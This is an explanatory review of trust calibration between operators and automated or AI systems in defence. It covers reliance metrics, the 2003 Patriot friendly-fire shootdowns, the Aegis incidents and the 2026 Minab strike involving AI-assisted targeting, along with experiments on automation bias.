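# Trust calibration, adaptability and coordination between people and machines in defence AI research

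## What calibrated trust is and why defence programmes study it

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches how trustworthy the machine is. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, where researchers developed it for autopilots, plant controllers and warning systems well before anyone applied it to modern AI. An operator (here, anyone who uses, supervises or commands an automated or AI system) can over-trust a system, by trusting it more than is warranted, or under-trust it, by trusting it less.

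Too much trust and too little have both done harm. In *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review, Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost benefits the controllers could have brought. Parasuraman and Riley had named both failures in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped.

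Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating trust, which is an attitude, with misuse and disuse, which are behaviours.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of having taken one. Under the last definition, researchers cannot ask whether trust leads people to take risks. Lee and See instead drew on a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, meaning what the operator actually does.

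Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust for a given task in given conditions. It is a property of the system and not part of the chain. A software update can raise it overnight without any operator noticing, and enemy jamming can lower it within seconds.

People do not always rely on an aid they trust. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. An operator who trusts the aid but has more confidence in her own ability will do the job by hand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as when a soldier's only map is the one on the screen.

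One laboratory study that Lee and See describe shows that people's decisions to rely on a machine depend on more than how trustworthy it is. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and let them hand over control of a pump. Some knew that an automatic controller would take over, while others believed that another operator would. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. When they believed they were dealing with a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others.

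So raising operators' trust scores does not necessarily mean that they use the system more. If they do, the programme still has to show that they use it at the right moments.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its current and past reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An operator might trust an aid that picks out drones on a radar screen because it has been right all week (performance), because she understands that it distinguishes drones from birds by how they move (process), or because she knows its makers built it for small drones over open ground, where she is using it (purpose).

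The scheme adapts an account of trust between people. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, trace it to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who proposed in 1995 that people judge one another on ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence is hard to apply to a machine, which has no good intentions to assess, so Lee and See used the designer's intentions instead.

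People also infer one kind of information from another, guessing at the process from the performance or at the performance from the purpose. Lee and See argue that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one. An operator who knows only that the aid has always worked has no other reason to trust it the first time it fails. The bases can also form in different orders. Trust between people often starts with reliability and ends in something like faith, but Muir and Moray found that operators of automation could start with faith, particularly when they had read a description of what the automation was for.

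Performance seems to affect trust the most, at least in the military experiments that have tested this. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe a US Department of Defense study in which people worked with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied an infantry squad. Their trust fell when the mule made errors, and a display that made its workings more transparent did not reduce the drop. In another study, with a robot on reconnaissance missions, explanations had no significant effect on trust when the robot was already reliable. This is thin evidence for a general rule, and Konaev and colleagues call for more research, but it casts doubt on the idea that good explanations can make up for a bad sensor.

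Hoff and Bashir published a second scheme in 2015, which starts from the operator rather than the system and separates trust into three layers. As McGrath and colleagues summarise it, dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust automation in general, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the current workload, the risk, the difficulty of the task, and the operator's mood and available attention. Learned trust comes from experience of how the technology performs.

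The layers matter in practice because a programme can influence only some of them. Training changes learned trust, though not always for the better. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that it can reduce complacency by teaching people how reliable a system really is, but also evidence that familiarity can lead to over-reliance. They use the US Army's Patriot missile crews of 2003 as an example of all three layers encouraging too much trust. Disposition is mostly fixed before an operator arrives. In a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures in one condition than those who scored low (53.4 per cent against 18.7 per cent). Lee and See tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances; if so, screening out trusting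 recruits would be a mistake.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate using a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the operator's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. The area above the diagonal represents over-trust, which leads to misuse, and the area below it represents what they call distrust, which leads to disuse.

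Calibration alone does not capture resolution, which is how finely trust changes as capability changes. An operator with poor resolution trusts an aid nearly as much at its worst as at its best, so her line on the graph is almost flat. She is perfectly calibrated at the point where that line crosses the diagonal, but everywhere else she trusts the aid too much or too little.

The third property, specificity, can be functional or temporal. An operator with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode separately. For example, she may trust the aid to track an aircraft but doubt its guess about whose aircraft it is. An operator with high temporal specificity adjusts her trust from moment to moment, including when changes in the surroundings affect what the system can do. An operator with low temporal specificity responds only to the system's long-run record.

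### Counting misplaced reliance

Researchers can count reliance more easily than they can see trust. The two basic measures are conditional probabilities, in which the bar reads "given that":

Over-reliance rate = P(accept | AI wrong) = wrong outputs the operator accepts ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance rate = P(reject | AI right) = correct outputs the operator rejects ÷ all correct outputs

Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations on whether radar contacts are friendly or hostile. Eighty come in clear conditions, where it is right 95 per cent of the time. Twenty come under jamming, where it is right half the time. That makes 76 + 10 = 86 correct recommendations and 14 wrong ones. The operator alone is right 75 per cent of the time in both conditions.

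| What the operator does | Correct decisions | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 75 | 0 of 14 (0%) | 86 of 86 (100%) |
| Accepts everything | 86 | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 86 (0%) |
| Accepts only in clear conditions | 76 + 15 = 91 | 4 of 14 (29%) | 10 of 86 (12%) |

Suppose the operator accepts the aid's label whenever she thinks the aid is more likely to be right than she is. If she puts its reliability at 70 per cent in all conditions, she ignores it and gets 75 right. If she puts it at 86 per cent in all conditions, she accepts every label and gets 86 right. The higher trust improves her results and is exactly calibrated on average. But it has no resolution, meaning that it doesn't change with conditions, so she still accepts the aid's labels during jamming.

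Suppose training then teaches her to expect 90 per cent in clear conditions and 80 per cent under jamming. Both figures are closer to the truth than before, but 80 is still above the 75 she expects of herself, so she accepts everything and still scores 86. Her behaviour changes, and her score rises to 91, only when her trust under jamming drops below her confidence in herself. The amount of trust, its accuracy and the results can therefore change separately, and a study that measured only one of them would have missed the others.

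The over-reliance rates in the table can also mislead. The operator who gets 91 decisions right has a rate of 29 per cent, while the one who ignores the aid has a rate of zero but gets 16 fewer decisions right. The better operator accepts four wrong outputs, all in clear conditions, where accepting was sensible and the errors are identifiable only in hindsight. A low over-reliance rate means little by itself, because anyone can achieve it by refusing all advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point more generally, describing appropriate reliance as both using advice when it helps and setting it aside when it does not.

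Deciding what counts as accepting the aid's answer is harder than it looks from the formulas. The crudest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of the operator's decisions that match the aid's. When there are only two possible labels, an operator who never looks at the aid will still match it often. If her errors are independent of the aid's, the two will agree 68 times in the 100 above, and an evaluator could mistake that for heavy reliance.

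Many experiments therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the measures that this allows. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer; for the operator who never looks, it is zero. It still does not show whether switching was wise, so two further measures split the disagreements by who was right:

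Relative AI reliance = times the person was wrong at first and switched to correct advice ÷ all times the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

Relative self-reliance = times the person was right at first and kept to it against wrong advice ÷ all times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

These leave out every case where the person and the system agreed from the start. The traditional view includes those cases, so when both were right at first and the person stays right, it counts that as appropriate reliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, many of which the competing views label differently.

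Researchers have not settled which to use. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found that ten took the traditional view, ten took the newer "appropriateness" view and two took a third. Two studies may therefore both report "over-reliance" but measure different quantities. Defence readers have another reason to be careful with this literature, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Lee and See cite work by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

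### When good calibration does not help

The jamming example assumes that jamming hurts the aid but not the operator. Suppose it hurts both. She is still right in 75 of 100 cases overall, but now that means 65 of the 80 clear cases and 10 of the 20 jammed ones. If she trusts the aid only in clear conditions, her trust is as well placed as it can be, but she gets 76 + 10 = 86 cases right, the same as if she accepted all the aid's answers.

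The trust chapter of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, cites several experiments in which calibrated trust was not enough for superior performance. It quotes the researchers Chiou and Lee, who explain that calibration does not matter when the person and the automation do well and badly on the same cases. Besides calibrated trust, a team needs a person who can do something useful when the machine fails.

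Chiou and Lee add that it can be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person's attention for something more important. An operator with six other contacts to watch might reasonably accept the aid's labels even under jamming. She over-relies by the formulas above, but whether she really does depends on how she uses the time she saves, which the formulas leave out.

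### How researchers measure trust itself

Researchers measure trust in three ways. In questionnaires, operators rate their own trust on a scale. Behavioural measures record what operators do, such as whether they take the system's advice or comply with its requests. Physiological measures record bodily signs of anxiety or vigilance, for example with electrodes that pick up brain activity or cameras that classify facial expressions, and researchers infer trust from those states.

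Only behavioural measures can provide the reliance rates, while questionnaires are the only way to ask operators directly about their trust. Physiological measures need not interrupt the work, but they indicate trust less directly, since a racing heart may reflect doubt about the machine or just a hard turn.

The National Academies committee doubts that a single scale from trust to distrust is enough. When highly reliable automation fails, people's trust has tended to split into two clusters rather than decline generally, and differences in their disposition to trust do not explain the split well. The committee hypothesises that looking for reasons to trust a teammate and actively suspecting one are separate modes, and that people switch between them. The distinction is useful in military settings, where an operator may doubt a system because it performs poorly or because she thinks someone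 has hacked it. The second suspicion can be correct even when the system has performed without fault so far.

### Coordination, and systems that change

A human-machine team consists of people and at least one machine whose tasks depend on each other, though whether the machine should be called a teammate is disputed. The team members need to coordinate, which means timing and dividing their work and adjusting to each other as they do it. The National Academies committee, following Chiou and Lee, distinguishes this from cooperation, which means negotiating over goals when they differ. Two drones coordinate when they take turns refuelling so that one is always watching a road. A unit cooperates when it gives up its own drone so that a neighbouring unit can watch a more important road.

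Most research on trust assumes that everyone shares a goal. The committee considers this assumption unsafe in military operations, where a system may draw on more information than the person working with it and act in ways that look wrong to that person. The person may then distrust the system even though it is performing well. Calibration as Lee and See describe it does little to help, because the person's doubt is about the system's goal.

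Teams also need machines that adjust to people. An adaptable system is one that its user changes, as when a commander sets how far a drone may stray from its route without permission. An adaptive system changes itself in response to its user or the situation, as when an aid detects that an operator has too much to do and takes over some of her radio traffic. The committee uses two related terms, directability for the ability to influence another's behaviour and be influenced in turn, and responsivity for how effectively the automation adapts to the person and the situation. It suggests that responsivity may be a more useful aim for teams than transparency.

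Adaptation can make trust harder to calibrate, though. An operator may learn what an adaptive system can do, but each time the system changes, her trust may no longer match its abilities. Konaev and colleagues cite Heather Roff and David Danks, who argue that a battlefield is a dangerous place to learn the preferences of a weapon that keeps adapting. With an adaptable system, the operator makes the changes herself, so she at least knows when something has changed.

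### Why armed forces study trust, and how much they do

The military case for studying trust starts with practical benefits and risks. Konaev and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and uncrewed vehicles behind it would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. An army loses this benefit if its soldiers refuse to use the convoy, and if they trust it too much, its failures can kill them or others. The remaining soldiers also have more sensing and deciding to do than a full crew would. People over-rely on machines more often under heavy workload, so the technology creates some of the conditions in which operators misjudge it.

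In war, an opponent may deliberately lower a system's reliability at the worst moment, whereas in most civilian settings reliability drifts or varies with the weather. This makes resolution unusually valuable in war. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, written at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Mayer (2023) argues that the risks of badly calibrated trust are lowest in data analysis, higher in autonomous vehicles and weapons, and highest in software that supports commanders' decisions. The risks also accumulate, because a commander who accepts an AI's plan is also trusting the autonomous units that will carry it out and the algorithms that interpret their sensor data.

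Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes directly studied trust in teams of people and machines. They searched the military's research budget documents for the 2020 fiscal year and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 per cent) and 11 of 287 related to AI (about 4 per cent). They concluded that defence research mostly tried to "build trust into the system" by making it more reliable, robust, transparent or explainable.

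The count is crude, as they acknowledge. Many more components used related words such as "assurance" or "explainability", and a programme can study trust without putting the word in a budget line. Their underlying point still holds. Reliability and robustness make a system more trustworthy, but as the jamming example shows, an operator can still rely on a system that is very trustworthy most of the time in the conditions where it fails.

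The imbalance that CSET described is well documented for 2020 and probably still existed in 2023. Mayer wrote in October 2023 that academic research on trust in military applications was "less plentiful" than research on commercial ones. This is consistent with CSET's finding, but Mayer was judging the academic literature, whereas CSET had counted budget lines. The National Academies committee made a somewhat different complaint in 2022, that a good deal of research dealt with calibrating trust so that people rely on automation, but too little dealt with how trust develops among several people and machines over time. However, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has funded research centred on people, including a programme to measure pilots' trust during flight and another to measure whether an AI adviser improves a team. Neither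 CSET's count nor Mayer's judgement can show whether the imbalance persists in 2026.

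## Patriot missile crews in 2003: over-trust in a fielded system

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Researchers often use the incidents as examples of over-trust in automation, and investigators found that the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. But they also found a faulty transponder, missing codes, missing communications equipment and software suited to a different kind of war, all of which are competing explanations for the incidents.

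A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where operators watch the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats but cannot fire until an operator gives permission. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, far above the airliners and friendly fighters that share Patriot's airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for operators to control each step by hand. Hawley writes that the Army left that war "very full of itself regarding Patriot". By 2002, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to CSET's *AI Safety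 and Automation Bias* (2024).

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned against this in a 1992 paper, without success. He is therefore not a neutral witness, though the other investigations agree with much of what he found.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning local time. It had just begun its descent, and was at about 18,000 feet, when the missile hit it. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

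The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The symbol was heading straight for them. The Patriot computer classifies such missiles by how they fly and by their failure to answer an identification signal. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a jet descending towards its own runway met them. The crew sent the identification signal and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

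The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraq's actual weapons or how to spot a false alarm. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Tornado did not answer for two reasons. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. The battery could send the encrypted version, Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not use the unencrypted version, Mode 1, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio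 relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. It also left the crew with a poor picture of other aircraft nearby.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If the crew over-trusted the system, they were following their instructions when they did so.

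### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began putting their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

Eleven days later, a Patriot unit shot down Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala as he was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. There are two accounts of how it happened.

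Central Command gave its account in a summary released in December 2004, which The Washington Post covered in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and judged that the supposed missile was aimed at it and the unit it was defending. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

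In Hawley's version, the track that started the engagement came from electromagnetic interference between radars, not from an aircraft, and appeared on the screen as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired by itself. Patriot's newer interceptor carries its own seeker, which searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet instead.

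The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, the fact that matters most for a study of trust. They also differ on blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, while Hawley holds that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He adds that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, whereas Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if Central Command rejected the recommendation.

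There is also no figure for the F/A-18 comparable to the Tornado crew's one minute. In its 2002 guidance, which CSET quotes, the Army warned only that the time for decisions about ballistic missiles was "very limited".

### How much over-trust explains

The causes separate fairly cleanly on paper:

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | The jet's descent met very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile | Crews took the jet for a ballistic missile, or interference created a false track |
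| Missing identification data | Transponder fault, no Mode 1 codes, weak link to headquarters | Reports from other Patriot units seemed to confirm the error |
| Crew inexperience | Little training on false alarms | Tactical director may not have known what "ready" would do |
| Automatic mode | The crew made the decision to fire | The launcher fired by itself (Hawley), or on an order (Central Command) |
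| Organisational habit | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | The same training, with standby as a makeshift safety catch |

The transponder failure and the crew's over-trust are hard to separate in practice. Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister, said when he announced the release of the summary of the Tornado findings to Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004), and the board's conclusions support this. The board found that a Mode 4 reply from the aircraft's transponder would have prevented the engagement, and that a delay in firing probably would have too. A more doubtful crew would therefore probably have saved the Tornado even with a broken transponder. Since removing either cause might have been enough, there is no sensible way to divide the blame into percentages.

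The system deserved less trust than the crew gave it, mainly because friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days. If the computer had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about nine false alarms alongside nine real ones. Only about half of its alarms would then have been right, even though it had classified more than 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties correctly. Against hundreds of missiles and few aircraft, the same computer's alarms would almost always have been right.

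The board similarly concluded, without a calculation, that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. In the terms of the previous section, the crews' trust had poor resolution because they had learned to trust the system equally in both kinds of war.

Even with better-calibrated trust, the crew might still have shot down the Tornado. A crew who thought there was an even chance that the target was a missile might well fire anyway, because a real missile could kill them if they waited. The crew needed a way to identify the target within a minute, and the transponder, the codes and the link to headquarters had all failed to provide one.

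If Hawley's version is right, over-trust explains even less of the F/A-18 shootdown. By then the commanders trusted the automatic mode less, which is why the launchers were on standby, and the fatal mistake was about which mode the batteries were in. In Central Command's version, over-trust plays a larger part because the operators treated several reports as independent evidence. Two Patriot batteries with the same kind of radar can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

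Crew inexperience is harder to separate from trust. The Ministry of Defence called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", FlightGlobal called them "newly trained", and a British press report in the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced. These descriptions are compatible if full training was limited. Hawley reports that the Army had cut Patriot crews' training and experience after 1991, and that courses concentrated on certification. The Army's board decided that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Inexperience probably caused much of the over-trust, since an operator who has seen few false alarms has little idea when to expect one.

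Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied the incidents in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, then the head of air defence artillery. Vane had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that the team blamed "automation misuse" by the crews, but also "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to supervise the rest. The team traced the crews' failings to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts even more weight on the early decisions, and includes the Patriot incidents among its cases for the theory that flawed procurement and software development contribute to military accidents.

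All this evidence comes from accident investigations, which can establish a sequence of causes but not how often the crews were right to accept or reject the system's outputs. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so their under-reliance rate was 0 of 9 if those nine are taken as the system's correct outputs. Calculating their over-reliance rate requires the number of times Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft, including the times when a crew noticed and held fire, and nobody has published that number. The crews accepted two wrong outputs, which would be all of them if Patriot made two such errors but only 4 per cent if it made 50.

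Armed Forces Journal reports that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. This is the share of firings that were mistakes, so it excludes every occasion when a crew correctly held fire. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even with access to classified briefings, the board often found too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

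### What changed afterwards

The first response was to stop relying on Patriot crews almost entirely. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled the units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view Patriot was out of the fight. The policy resembled that of the operator in the previous section who avoids all over-reliance by ignoring the aid. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage.

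The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It replaced the standby workaround that had failed in the F/A-18 incident. Trainers also began using scenarios like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, which comes closer to improving resolution. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that the Army still moved people on before they became proficient, and that similar errors continued to occur in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

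He now also doubts that training can ever be enough. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for hours, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. Weapon Safe requires a person to approve every launch, but an inadequately trained crew that approves everything has in effect returned the system to automatic mode. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was already in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target.

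### The Navy's Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground troops, and it has similar modes, including one that fires without human input unless somebody halts it. CSET compares the two because the services use them so differently. The Army organised its crews to prefer the system's decisions, while the Navy preferred people's. On a Navy ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that the IFF equipment might well be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible to check a contact that gave no reply.

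That might not have saved the Tornado. The same passage told crews who were short of time to assume that a contact without the correct IFF response was an enemy, so a Navy crew with one minute left might also have fired.

The Navy's approach has also failed, but differently. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, its crew had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to CSET, the crew reported a military aircraft descending even though Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing.

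The Vincennes crew did not rely on a correct output, the opposite of the Patriot crews' error, but this does not show that they distrusted Aegis. CSET writes that they did not seem to recognise the information, and an operator who misreads a display under stress has not decided whether to believe it. *Machine Failing* includes the Vincennes among its cases of flawed procurement and software, which suggests that Aegis may have contributed even though its data were right, for example by making the correct altitude hard to read. The 1991 manual does not show what the Navy taught in 1988, because the Navy may have written it with the Vincennes in mind.

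A more recent Aegis accident makes the contrast between the services look weaker. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. Both aircrew ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had just taken over and did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, so returning jets appeared as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly. The Navy's investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported, but they also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*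 (2025) reported that the Navy then spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

Both the Gettysburg accident and the loss of the Tornado involved a friendly jet returning home, an IFF failure that the people who needed to know about it had missed, and a crew expecting missiles. The Gettysburg accident happened in the service that CSET presents as favouring human judgement. This makes it harder to believe that the Army's culture of trust was the decisive cause in 2003, although one accident cannot show which culture is safer overall.

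### AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The debate over how much military staff rely on machines has since moved to AI that helps choose targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

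The US military was using the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies and ranks possible targets, and recommends weapons. It also uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to help rank targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. This pace worries critics, but the average doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target, because many people work at once and planners can prepare targets beforehand.

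The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so few official details are available. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps staff get through large amounts of information while people make the final decision on what to strike and when. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had given Maven outdated data.

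Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that an analyst noticed some of the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database therefore still listed the site as a military facility. The officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

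If that is right, the staff trusted Maven to do something it was not doing. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike it built new tools to find inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. Lee and See would call the staff's error one of functional specificity, because Maven could be good at combining intelligence and still be no use for checking whether the intelligence was current.

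Critics doubt that having a person make the final decision is much of a safeguard. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September argued that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-supported decisions under human control. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding concerns the attack's lawfulness and does not establish the AI's role.

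Cooper's claim that people make the final decision could be true even if some of them relied too heavily on Maven, just as a Patriot operator could authorise a launch without checking the target. The reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school independently. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site, but a recommendation is not a decision, and the question is what the staff did with it.

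There is no public measure of how much staff relied on Maven. The only direct claim about reliance comes from unnamed officials, and nobody has released figures for how many of Maven's recommendations were wrong, how many the staff rejected or how long they spent on each. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, but that figure describes the system, not its users, and object recognition does not appear to be what failed at Minab. After the Tornado was shot down, the RAF published how long the Patriot crew had to decide, what their training emphasised and which checks had failed. The Pentagon has not yet published as much about the people who approved the Minab strike.

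## Experiments on when people accept wrong AI advice

In an experiment, unlike in the Patriot and Minab cases, researchers decide when the advice is wrong and can count how often people take it. But most participants are members of the public with nothing at stake.

### The nine-country aircraft experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. They surveyed about 1,000 people each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

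Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After each answer, a "team member" usually made a recommendation, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

The recommendation varied in three ways, making eight conditions. It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and the advice was either correct or incorrect. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer. Because the conditions were assigned at random, the advice was right only about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be.

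Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Most factors had a small effect on this rate. When the adviser was an AI, describing it as well tested raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points, and a harder round raised it by 3.5. Each correct practice round lowered it by 1.1. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, so many participants had little chance of recognising bad advice.

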